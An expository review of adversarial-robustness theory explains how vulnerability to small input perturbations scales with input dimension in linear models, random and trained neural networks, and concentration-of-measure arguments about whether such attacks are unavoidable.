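The table is for the minimum-norm fit with a fixed number of samples. The shift in the bottom right cell grows as √d, so the adversarial risk, which scales with the square of the shift, grows in proportion to d.

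Dividing the inputs by √d and keeping ε fixed is equivalent to leaving the inputs alone and multiplying ε by √d, so the attacker can do more damage without a cleverer attack. Pixels on a 0-to-1 scale keep their range at any resolution, so the first row is the natural one for images. The last row applies to a pipeline that rescales every input to length 1, because each feature then gets smaller as d grows but the cap on changing it doesn't.

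Ribeiro and Schön argue that some influential demonstrations of high-dimensional vulnerability contain this mismatch without stating it. They cite Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument and a classification example by Tsipras and colleagues in which many weak features together predict the label.

### Many weak features

In a regression version of the Tsipras example, the outcome y is normally distributed with variance 1, and each of the d features has mean y/√d and noise of variance 1/d. A predictor that gives every feature a weight of 1/√d averages out the noise, so its prediction is centred on y with variance 1/d. Its risk is therefore 1/d, which goes to zero as features are added. But the L1 norm of its weights is √d, so its risk under L-infinity perturbations of a fixed size grows without limit.

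With a per-feature cap of 0.1, the predictor's adversarial risk rises from about 1.2 at 100 features to about 100 at 10,000. Always predicting zero would give a risk of 1. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the same predictor's risk falls from about 0.036 to 0.012 over the same range. Ribeiro and Schön found a similar pattern when they fitted the weights to training data with the minimum-norm solution instead of choosing them by hand.

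The example is correct, but all of the growth comes from how the features are scaled. A single feature has a standard deviation of 0.14 when d = 100 and 0.014 when d = 10,000, so the cap of 0.1 is less than one standard deviation at d = 100 and seven at d = 10,000. If we multiply the features by √d to undo the scaling, the weights become 1/d and their L1 norm is 1, so a perturbation within the cap can move the prediction by at most 0.1 however many features there are. The risk under attack then falls towards 0.01 as d grows. Each feature here is equally informative at every d, unlike in the previous section's Gaussian example with a fixed total signal, where each feature became less informative relative to its own noise.

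### Features that share hidden causes

Independent features made the model robust to L2 attacks mainly by making it unresponsive. Ribeiro and Schön therefore ran a second experiment in which extra features improve the predictions. Twenty hidden factors determine the outcome, apart from noise with variance 0.1. The model sees only d features, each of which mixes the factors and adds noise of variance 1. On average, half of a feature's variance is noise, so each new feature is another imperfect measurement of the same factors.

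The experiment fitted the minimum-norm solution to 200 samples, attacked it with a budget of 0.1 and was repeated ten times. Once the number of features, d, exceeded the number of samples, the ordinary risk kept falling as d grew, and it fell well below the lowest value it had reached with fewer features than samples. The L2 adversarial risk did the same, whether the inputs were divided by √d or by √(log d). The L-infinity adversarial risk grew in proportion to d with the √d scaling and stayed roughly constant with the √(log d) scaling.

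This is better evidence that extra features can help against an L2 attacker, because the model becomes both more accurate and more robust. It can spread its reliance on each hidden factor over more measurements, so it can make the same prediction with less total weight.

### When the model fits noise

The L2 benefit can disappear if the model fits noisy labels exactly. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied data in which many directions have little variance. Under suitable conditions, the minimum-norm solution can fit every noisy training label while its risk on new data, measured against the true rule, goes to zero. They proved that unless the label noise is very small, the solution's L2 adversarial risk grows without limit as the number of samples increases, even though the true rule is robust.

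To fit noise in the labels, the model puts large weights on directions in which the data hardly vary. Those weights have almost no effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them by moving an input in those directions. If the labels contain no noise, the fit is a projection of the true weights and remains robust. Hao and Zhang showed that, under some further conditions, ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm of the weights, cannot make both the standard and adversarial risks small at any penalty strength.

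A milder version occurs with the independent features above. With inputs divided by √d, the squared L2 norm of the fit approaches n times the sum of r² and the noise variance, so more training data makes the model easier to attack.

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) proved that no method that fits noisy labels exactly, linear or not, can achieve the best possible robustness for smooth functions. An attacker can move an input onto a nearby training point whose label is badly wrong, and the model will reproduce the error. A larger training set puts more of these points within the attacker's reach.

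### What adversarial training, ridge and lasso change

Adversarial training of a linear regression minimises the average of (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q)² over the training samples. Ribeiro and Schön point out that this problem is convex, so standard solvers can find the best weights without simulating an attack. The formula resembles ridge regression under an L2 budget and lasso under an L-infinity budget. Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the L1 norm of the weights, which tends to set many of them to zero.

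Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, fitted both lasso and L-infinity adversarial training to 10 measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. The two methods produced almost identical sequences of weights as their strength varied. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, showed that if L2 adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent converges, it converges to a ridge solution.

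Ribeiro and Schön tested whether ridge regression, lasso, and L2 and L-infinity adversarial training stop the L-infinity risk from growing with the number of features, d. They used the hidden-factor data with 100 samples and divided the inputs by √d, the worst scaling for the defender. The L1 norm of the weights kept growing with d under ridge regression, however strong the penalty. L2 adversarial training behaved similarly until its budget was large enough to set every weight to zero. Lasso and L-infinity adversarial training prevented this growth, and their risk under an L-infinity cap of 0.01 did not keep rising.

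A defender therefore seems to need to penalize the norm that the attacker exploits. But part of the protection again comes from the model responding less to its inputs. As the inputs shrink, the model needs a larger L1 norm to make the same predictions, and with enough features a strong lasso penalty drives all the weights to zero.

Adversarial training with a small budget may have no effect on the fitted model. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that with more features than samples, every training budget up to some threshold gives exactly the minimum-norm solution, where the norm is the dual of the attack's norm. To see why, consider a single sample with y = 1 and x of L2 length 1, and let the weights be a times x. The error under an L2 attack is then |1 − a| + εa for a between 0 and 1. If ε is below 1, increasing a always reduces this error, so training fits the sample exactly with a = 1. If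 ε is above 1, the best choice jumps to a = 0. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes gradually with λ and fits the sample exactly only when λ = 0.

In their experiments, the threshold relative to the typical size of the input rose with the number of features per sample. A model that minimises the norm matched to the attack can therefore gain robustness from extra features without adversarial training. This benefit doesn't carry over to a different attack. Their upper bound on the extra error grows as √d when a fit that minimises the L2 norm faces an L-infinity attack.

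### Attacks that leave the true label alone

All of these risks compare the attacked prediction with the original y, but changing the input may also change the correct answer. In the earlier case of 10,000 independent features, suppose the true weights are equal and have a total L2 length of 1. An attack with an L-infinity cap of 0.1 could then move the true value by up to 10, but the fitted model's prediction by only about 0.8. It seems odd to penalize the model because its prediction changes.

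Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, isolate attacks that clearly cause model errors. These consistent attacks change the model's label without changing the true rule's score. This condition is stricter than preserving the true label, so counting only consistent attacks gives a lower bound on the errors that label-preserving attacks can cause.

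If the true rule is linear with weights w\*, a consistent attacker may only use perturbations δ with w\*·δ = 0, which leave the true rule's output unchanged. Under an L2 budget ε, a consistent attack on a model with weights w exists when ε times the length of the part of w perpendicular to w\* is at least the model's margin, |w·x|. An unrestricted attacker can use the whole length of w. If the cosine of the angle between w and w\* is 0.5, the consistent attacker needs a budget 1.15 times as large as the unrestricted one. At a cosine of 0.99 it needs 7.1 times as much, and with perfect alignment no consistent attack exists. More training data improves the alignment, which is why the error from consistent attacks fell faster than the ordinary robust error as Vilucchio and colleagues added samples.

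They also found how the budget must scale with the number of features, d, for attacks to change some labels but not nearly all. They let the number of samples grow in proportion to d and gave each feature a variance of 1/d, so that the typical L2 length of an input stayed near 1. The required budget then shrinks as 1/√d for L2 and as 1/d for L-infinity. With one sample per feature, an L2 budget of about 1/√d was enough to flip half of the labels.

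For features with variance 1, both budgets are √d times larger. The critical L2 budget then stays constant and the critical L-infinity cap shrinks as 1/√d. This matches the standard-deviation comparison for the minimum-norm fit above. Restricting the attacker to consistent changes makes each attack weaker, but it doesn't change how the critical budget scales with d unless the model is almost perfectly aligned with the truth. (Sparse weights can behave differently.)

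Vilucchio and colleagues also varied the number of observed features while the attacker perturbed a fixed set of hidden variables underlying them. This tests the effect of a larger model more than the effect of a larger attack surface. Over the range they plotted, the total error under consistent attacks fell as they added features, while the share of inputs that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it stayed level or rose slightly. A two-layer neural network with 256 hidden units showed the same two trends. Their theory for the linear model predicts that both trends reverse when features vastly outnumber samples.

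## Why should neural networks be more vulnerable when their inputs are larger?

Results for linear models don't automatically apply to neural networks, because a network's score isn't a fixed weighted sum of its inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended those results by studying how steeply a network's loss rises around each input. They wanted an explanation that doesn't depend on the data. Earlier proofs of high-dimensional vulnerability assumed that the data spread out over many dimensions, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph become more alike as the resolution rises, so a sharper image should be easier to classify. If networks become more vulnerable anyway, they argued, the cause is probably the networks themselves. This is still unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found in 2026 that larger images were easier to attack across several architectures, but they leave open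 whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### How the gradient determines the damage

As in the linear case, the largest increase in loss within a small budget ε depends on a dual norm:

damage ≈ ε‖g‖_q,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of d slopes with one for each feature.

To check this approximation on larger changes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10. They used several training methods and let the attack change each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. With every method, the networks fell close to a single curve relating the average gradient norm to the share of labels the attack could change. However, the approximation underestimated the rise in loss on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which was about twice that predicted from the gradient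 at the original image, because the slopes were steeper nearby.

### Counting paths through an untrained network

Training starts from random weights. Under the usual scheme, He initialisation, the weights entering a neuron have mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of its inputs. This is enough to work out the gradient.

In a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and one output, a single pixel can affect the output along 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths. The slope of the output with respect to that pixel is the sum, over the active paths, of the product of each path's three weights. ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, block a signal about half the time. Each step of a path therefore contributes a mean square of 2/n × ½ = 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to that layer, and a whole path contributes 1/784 × 1/100 × 1/50. Different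 paths are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to 5,000 times this, or 1/784. The widths of the hidden layers cancel out, so the typical slope is 1/√784 = 1/28 here and 1/√d for a network with d inputs.

A neater version of the argument covers less regular networks. It uses a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing one incoming connection at random at each neuron, until it reaches an input feature. The probability that the walk ends at a given feature equals the mean square slope for that feature. These probabilities sum to 1, so the squared L2 length of the gradient averages 1 regardless of the architecture or d. If the walk is equally likely to reach every feature, the mean square slope for each is 1/d.

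With d slopes of size 1/√d, the q-norm of the gradient is (d × d^(−q/2))^(1/q), or d^(1/q − 1/2).

Strictly, these are the slopes of the logits, the network's scores for each class before conversion to probabilities. The loss gradient combines these slopes with weights that depend on the probabilities. If a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the L2 length of its loss gradient is about 0.95. If it gives the correct class 99% and spreads the rest evenly, the length is about 0.01, even though the logits are just as steep. Neither number depends on d, so the exponent is unchanged. But comparing loss damage between two models can mislead if one is more confident.

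### One network, three budgets

Multiplying the gradient norm by a fixed ε gives a different result for each norm. The table shows what the theory predicts when a colour image grows from 64 to 256 pixels per side, which raises the input dimension d sixteenfold, from 12,288 to 196,608.

| Budget | Gradient norm grows as | Damage with ε unchanged | Budget after rescaling by d^(1/p) | Damage with the rescaled budget |
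|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | √d | 4 times as large | Unchanged | 4 times as large |
| L2 | Constant | Unchanged | 4 times as large | 4 times as large |
| L1 | 1/√d | A quarter as large | 16 times as large | 4 times as large |

(The L1 figure slightly flatters the defender. An L1 attacker uses the steepest slope, and the steepest of d random slopes exceeds a typical one by a factor that grows roughly as √(log d).)

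Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless report growth of √d under every norm, because they let the budget grow as ε_∞ × d^(1/p). The powers then combine as

d^(1/p) × d^(1/q − 1/2) = d^(1 − 1/2) = √d,

since 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm drops out because the rescaling gives every attacker enough budget to change all d features by ε_∞. So the conclusion that larger inputs make networks weaker against any Lp attack holds for budgets that grow with d. Someone who keeps an L2 budget of 1 at every image size should expect no change from this theory.

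The rescaled L1 budget is also rather artificial. With ε_∞ = 0.01 and 10,000 features, the budget is 100. The formula assumes that the attacker spends all of it on one pixel, but a pixel can't change by more than 1, so the attacker would have to spread it over at least 100 pixels. Spreading it reduces the predicted damage only slightly, because many slopes are of similar size, but a first-order approximation is not reliable for changes as large as the full brightness range.

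### What the theorem assumes

The path argument applies to networks without loops that meet these conditions:

- A ReLU follows every neuron after the input and blocks half of the signals, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path crosses the same layer twice.
- All weights have mean zero and variance 2/n.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and two weights entering the same neuron are uncorrelated.
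- Every input feature reaches the output through the same collection of layer sizes (the symmetry condition).

The symmetry condition is needed only to divide the gradient equally among the features. Without it, the result for a fixed L2 budget still holds, but the L1 norm of the gradient could be anywhere from about 1, if nearly all of the gradient is in one feature, to √d. Fully connected networks meet the condition exactly, and convolutional networks nearly meet it, with small deviations at the edges of the image. The result also holds for strided convolutions, which shrink the image by moving the filter several pixels at a time.

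Average pooling can stop vulnerability from growing with input dimension. It replaces each block of values with their mean, so a 2 × 2 block gives each value a fixed weight of 1/4. Random weights on four inputs, after allowing for the ReLU, have an effective size of about 1/2, so each such pooling layer halves the gradient. Doubling the side of an image doubles √d, and one extra pooling layer cancels that increase. If average pooling alone shrinks each channel of the image to a single pixel, the slopes fall to about 1/d and the L1 norm stops growing. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe such a network as completely robust, but their calculation shows only that its vulnerability doesn't depend on d. Smaller slopes also help only if the network's scores don't shrink by the same factor.

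They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks for each of three designs: average pooling, strided layers, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. Accuracy was similar across the designs, but the networks with average pooling were more robust. After training, however, their gradients were about ten times as large as the theory predicted.

The theorem also does not cover residual connections, because it assumes random weights with mean zero. A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to a later one unchanged, which amounts to a fixed weight of 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply but did not prove it.

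Starting with much smaller weights isn't a way out, because the signal in a deep network would fade before it reached the output.

### How far a random network's boundary is

Whether a label changes also depends on the margin, which is easy to estimate for a linear score with random weights. If the weights are independent standard normal numbers, the score w·x is typically about as large as ‖x‖₂, and the weights have an L2 length of about √d. The L2 distance to the decision boundary is therefore around

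‖x‖₂/√d.

When features have a typical size of 1, the input's length ‖x‖₂ is √d and this distance is about 1 at every d, or 1/√d of the input's length. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly, changes each feature by 1/√d of its typical size, which is 3.6% for MNIST's 784 features and 0.26% for the 150,528 features of an ImageNet photograph.

Between 2020 and 2026, several papers proved that nonlinear random networks behave the same way. These networks are untrained, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input that gives an output of the opposite sign.

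In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, following the gradient from almost any input flips the output within a distance of order ‖x‖₂/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including ones that another classifier could classify robustly. In a small experiment, they trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with every image scaled to a Euclidean norm of 28. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a few units, where one unit is 3.6% of the image's norm.

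*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for narrowing layers in two-layer networks and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. At an input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, so a step of roughly length 1 should be enough if the gradient doesn't change along the way. For smooth activation functions, the paper showed that the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, again up to logarithms. With 10,000 features this is about 1%, so the network is almost linear over the whole step. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, at least before training.

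*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, although the constant in its bound grows exponentially with that number. If the number of layers instead grows fast enough with d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples because it gives almost every input the same output.

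These proofs still limited how wide the layers could be, so extremely wide networks might still have been safer. Montanari and Wu (2022) ruled this out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their proof only needs the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, rather than everywhere around the input, a condition that holds at any width.

Convolutional networks took longer to analyse because they use the same weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any width, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. The d in its bound counts only the values at each position, not those in the whole image. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so the bound is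 too weak to be useful for such images.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained a perturbation size of ‖x‖₂/√d, where d is the dimension of the whole input, and showed that one gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation. The main difficulty was showing that no convolutional layer stretches its input by more than a constant factor. They used Fourier analysis to split each layer into small blocks that act separately, bounded the stretching in each block, and combined the bounds. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions.

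All of these results are upper limits on the distance to an adversarial example. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a matching lower limit for very wide random networks. For inputs of dimension d with features of constant size, this distance is at least of order √d in L1, constant in L2 and 1/√d in L-infinity, ignoring logarithmic factors. A larger input therefore doesn't help an attacker with a fixed L2 budget, but it reduces the L-infinity budget needed to fool the network.

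The proof by De Palma and colleagues also covers pooling and residual connections. They attacked 200 untrained residual networks at each input size, with ten random inputs per network, and the median distances closely followed all three scaling laws from about 100 features upwards. The guarantee weakens if the network shrinks the image before its final layers. Going from 32 × 32 positions to 8 × 8, for example, weakens it by a factor of four.

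### What changes after training

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so none of these theorems applies to a trained network. The evidence on whether the scaling survives training is mixed. In experiments with enlarged images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the L1 gradient norm stopped depending on d at the training images but kept growing as √d at the test images. They suggest that networks revert towards their initial behaviour away from the training data.

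De Palma and colleagues trained the same residual architecture separately on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, sorting each dataset into two groups. Training barely changed the L1 distance for MNIST but cut it roughly threefold for CIFAR-10. Each dataset had only one image size, so the experiment doesn't test how the distance scales with image size. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, did find the exponent 1/q in trained networks when they varied the share of features an attacker could change.

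Theory gives a separate reason to expect trained networks to be fragile, one that doesn't depend on their starting weights. Suppose there are m training examples at right angles to one another, each of length √d and with a label y of +1 or −1. Multiplying each example by its label, adding the results and dividing by d gives the weights of a linear classifier whose score for every example equals its label. These weights have an L2 length of √(m/d), so a change of length √(d/m) is enough to bring any example to the boundary. Each additional example makes the weights longer and reduces the change needed.

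A two-layer ReLU network can avoid this by reserving one neuron for each example and setting the thresholds so that only that neuron is active near the example. The slope at each example then comes from a single neuron, and flipping the output takes an L2 change of about √d/4.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that ordinary training doesn't find this robust solution. They studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual logistic loss, once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow moves it towards a solution that meets the standard optimality conditions for giving every example a score of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Small weights guarantee a wide margin in the input space for a linear model, but not for a ReLU network. They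 showed that if the examples are nearly orthogonal and neither class is too rare, then for every two-layer ReLU network that meets these conditions, a change of order √(d/m) is enough to flip its classification of any training example, as with the linear classifier.

The harmful perturbation is a multiple of the same label-weighted sum of the examples in the dataset. So one perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on every example and on every network that gradient flow could reach from that dataset, regardless of width.

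The table converts these distances for features of typical size 1. It leaves out logarithms, and constants except in the last row.

| Two-layer network | L2 change that flips the output | Fraction of input length | Change per feature, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1 | 1/√d | 0.01 |
| Trained on about d nearly orthogonal examples | At most 1 | 1/√d | 0.01 |
| Trained on about √d random examples | At most d^(1/4) | d^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
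| Robust solution for the same examples | About √d/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

The apparent effect of dimension in the trained rows comes mostly from the number of examples. Dividing the bound, √(d/m), by the input's length, √d, leaves 1/√m, which doesn't depend on d. With 100 orthogonal examples, the bound is about 10% of the input's length whether there are 1,000 features or 100,000. The number of features matters because it limits how many nearly orthogonal examples can fit. For a dataset of fixed size, the theorem gives no reason to expect perturbations with a fixed cap per feature to do more damage as features are added.

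The result also covers only the training examples, and the orthogonality condition restricts it to datasets of at most about d examples. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the same perturbation still flipped nearly all the labels when the dataset was much larger.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters. Each cluster has a single label and a centre of length √d, and the centres are nearly orthogonal. The dataset can be arbitrarily large. They proved that gradient flow produces a two-layer network that classifies new points accurately, but whose predictions flip after an L2 change much smaller than √d. Another network of the same type would withstand changes of order √d, so the data don't make this weakness unavoidable. The weakness persists even when the trained network has far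 more parameters than training examples. The proof covers ordinary training but not adversarial training, which minimises a different loss.

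## Does high-dimensional geometry make attacks unavoidable?

The results so far concern only linear fits, random networks and networks trained by gradient descent. A series of papers from 2018 onwards argued that, for some kinds of data, every possible classifier has adversarial examples near most inputs. The proofs depend only on where the volume of a high-dimensional space lies, not on weights or gradients, so if their assumptions held for real images, no architecture or training method could prevent these adversarial examples.

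### Most points lie close to any large region

The unit sphere in d dimensions is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions this is 0.01, and nearly every point lies within 0.05 of the equator, whichever direction one picks as north. Almost the whole southern hemisphere is therefore within 0.05 of the northern one.

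An isoperimetric inequality extends this to regions of any shape. The best-known such inequality states that, of all shapes with a given area, a circle has the shortest boundary. The corresponding result for the sphere is that, among regions covering at least half the surface, a hemisphere has the smallest area within a distance ε of it. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to put almost all points near any set of substantial probability.

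Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a version with explicit constants. The share of the sphere further than ε from such a region is at most

√(π/8) × e^(−(d−1)ε²/2).

For ε = 0.1, this is 38% with 100 dimensions, 0.4% with 1,000 and about 10⁻²² with 10,000.

This choice of units helps the attacker, as it did for the linear models whose inputs were rescaled to length 1. If features had a fixed size instead, the equivalent L2 budget would grow as √d.

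### Errors on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applies this geometry to a task whose two classes are points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. If a model misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, those errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they all sit in one cap around a pole. With d features, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins only about 2.33/√d above the equator. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.10 with 500 features and 0.023 with 10,000. Doubling the distance at 500 features would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

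Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the 500-dimensional task. For every network whose error rate they could measure, the average distance to an error was close to this limit. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that kept each point on its own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. But the spheres are only 0.3 apart, so an attacker who may leave the sphere can move any inner point halfway to the other class with a change of 0.15.

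The theorem applies only to models that make errors. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that a classifier can solve this task robustly by measuring the length of the input. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier by linking points that lie within a set distance of each other. At a suitable distance, the points on the inner sphere are all linked and those on the outer sphere are isolated. A small change to a test point doesn't alter this pattern.

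Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalised the argument beyond spheres. They proved that in any space where measure concentrates, including Gaussian data and the unit cube, no classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, can be robust, because an attacker can push a typical input into the region of errors with a small change. Their result does not apply to a perfect classifier either, since it has no such region.

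Real images seem to allow errors to be farther from typical inputs than the sphere does. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits but was an L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits on average. A convolutional network they trained had a 0.7% error rate, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. Digits vary much more in a few directions than in most others, so errors at the far end of one of those few directions are far from most images. Zhao concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

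### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator produces the images, instead of assuming that the data lie on a sphere. The generator turns k independent standard normal numbers, the latent variables, into an image. The paper also assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that two latent vectors a distance t apart produce images at most L × t apart, for some constant L.

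In the latent space, a flat boundary puts the fewest points within a given distance of it. This holds for any split of Gaussian data into two parts of given probabilities, and the generator's smoothness carries the result over to images. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images that a change of size η can move into another class is at least

1 − √(π/2) × e^(−(η/L)²/2).

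A change of 2L is enough for 83% of images. If the scaling makes images about as long as latent vectors, their typical length is √k, where k is the number of latent variables. With L = 1, the change is then 20% of the image's length for 100 latent variables and 2% for 10,000.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this bound. If the generator produces the same images with twice as many pixels per side, L and the norms of the images both roughly double, so the relative change stays about the same. The relevant dimension is the number of latent variables, which is closer to the intrinsic dimension of the data than to d.

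For CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 latent variables, the bound implied that a quarter of the images have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's norm. In tests on a quarter of the images, changes of about 0.02% were enough to fool two ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained one. The 10% limit is 50 times the value for the most robust network, so the bound leaves most of the vulnerability unexplained.

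The shape of a boundary can explain a large gap of this kind. Fawzi and colleagues compared a flat boundary in the latent space with a checkerboard of cells one unit wide. A latent change of 0.1 can move 8% of points across the flat boundary, regardless of the number of latent variables. With 100 latent variables, a change of the same size can move more than 99.99% of points across a checkerboard boundary.

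Their theorem also applies to people. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool human vision, then natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many latent variables. They suggest that L may have to be extremely large for a generator to fit real images.

### A proof that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues dropped both the generator and the need for errors. On the unit sphere, their proof for a class c goes as follows:

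1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c, and suppose that it covers at most half the sphere. (At most one class can violate this.)
2. Everything outside R then covers at least half the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, at most √(π/8) × e^(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the sphere is further than ε from it.
3. An input from class c is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε takes it out of R. All safe inputs therefore lie in the small remainder from step 2.
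4. Let V be the highest density of class c anywhere on the sphere, relative to a uniform distribution. The probability that an input from the class falls in the remainder is at most V times the remainder's share of the sphere.
5. The classifier therefore misclassifies, or an attacker can change the label of, at least 1 − V√(π/8) × e^(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the class.

If class c is uniform over half the sphere, V is 2, so with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 features, at least 99% of the class is misclassified or open to attack. The proof does not depend on the shape of R or on how it was chosen.

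The proof by Shafahi et al. covers perfect classifiers because it counts any attack that changes the prediction, even if the new prediction is correct. Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al. count only attacks that end in an error, a distinction described by Malekzadeh Goradel et al. When a perfect classifier changes its label, the altered input really does belong to another class. In that case, the theorem shows that the classes themselves lie close together, which is not a defect of the classifier. In practice, the two definitions nearly coincide because a small change to a photograph rarely alters what it shows.

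### From the sphere to the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in the unit cube, which has no simple counterpart to the hemisphere result, so Shafahi and colleagues started from Gaussian data. Drawing d independent standard normal numbers and replacing each number z with Φ(z) gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this step shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 times its original size. Expanding a region of the cube by ε therefore captures at least as much probability as expanding the matching Gaussian region by √(2π)ε, or about 2.5ε. The Gaussian result about flat boundaries then gives a lower bound on that probability.

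Let U be the highest density of the class in the cube, where a uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns a fraction f of the cube to the class, with f at most a half, the share of the class that is misclassified or open to an L2 attack of size ε is at least

1 − U × (1 − Φ(α + √(2π)ε)), where Φ(α) = 1 − f.

A simpler but weaker form is

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The original theorem has e^(−2πε²) here. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that this is a misprint and derive the version above from the original proof.

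For a class that is uniform over half the cube, U = 2, and an L2 budget of 1 reaches at least 98.6% of its inputs, regardless of d. The cube's diagonal is √d, so the same budget shrinks relative to the cube as d grows, from 1.8% of the diagonal with 3,072 features to 0.26% with 150,528. Random networks showed the same pattern in the previous section.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. The attacker first needs enough budget for the target region's expansion to cover half the cube. The rest of the argument is the same as before. If the target region has volume v, an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/v)/π) is sufficient. Even for a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, this is only 1.5 at any d. If the mean squared change per pixel stays fixed while d grows, the extra distance becomes negligible relative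 to the total L2 budget. However, this result holds only under the same limit on U as the untargeted one.

### Why the guarantee nearly disappears for an L-infinity cap

Shafahi and colleagues' cube bound has exactly the same form for an L-infinity budget, with ε now the cap on each feature. An L2 budget of 1 is modest, but an L-infinity cap of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image, and realistic caps are far smaller. With a common cap of 8/255, or about 0.031, and U = 2, the simpler formula gives a share below zero, which guarantees nothing. The tighter formula guarantees that 6% of the class is within reach, again at every d. For a class that is uniform over a thousandth of the cube, the guaranteed share rises to about 23%.

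A better proof could not raise the 6% bound much. Suppose inputs are uniform over the cube and a classifier labels them only by whether the first feature exceeds 0.5. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 8/255 can change the label only if the first feature is within 8/255 of 0.5. This holds for 16/255 of inputs, or about 6%. Changing the other features has no effect on the label.

Now suppose the classifier sums all the features and checks whether the total exceeds d/2. Each uniform feature has variance 1/12, so the total has a standard deviation of √(d/12). The attacker can shift the total by εd (ignoring the few features already near 0 or 1). That shift is ε√(12d) standard deviations, which is 0.34 with 10 features and 6.0 with 3,072.

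| Classifier | Budget | Inputs within reach, d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | L-infinity, 8/255 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Sum of all features | L-infinity, 8/255 | 27% | 72% | practically all |
| First feature only | L2, 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
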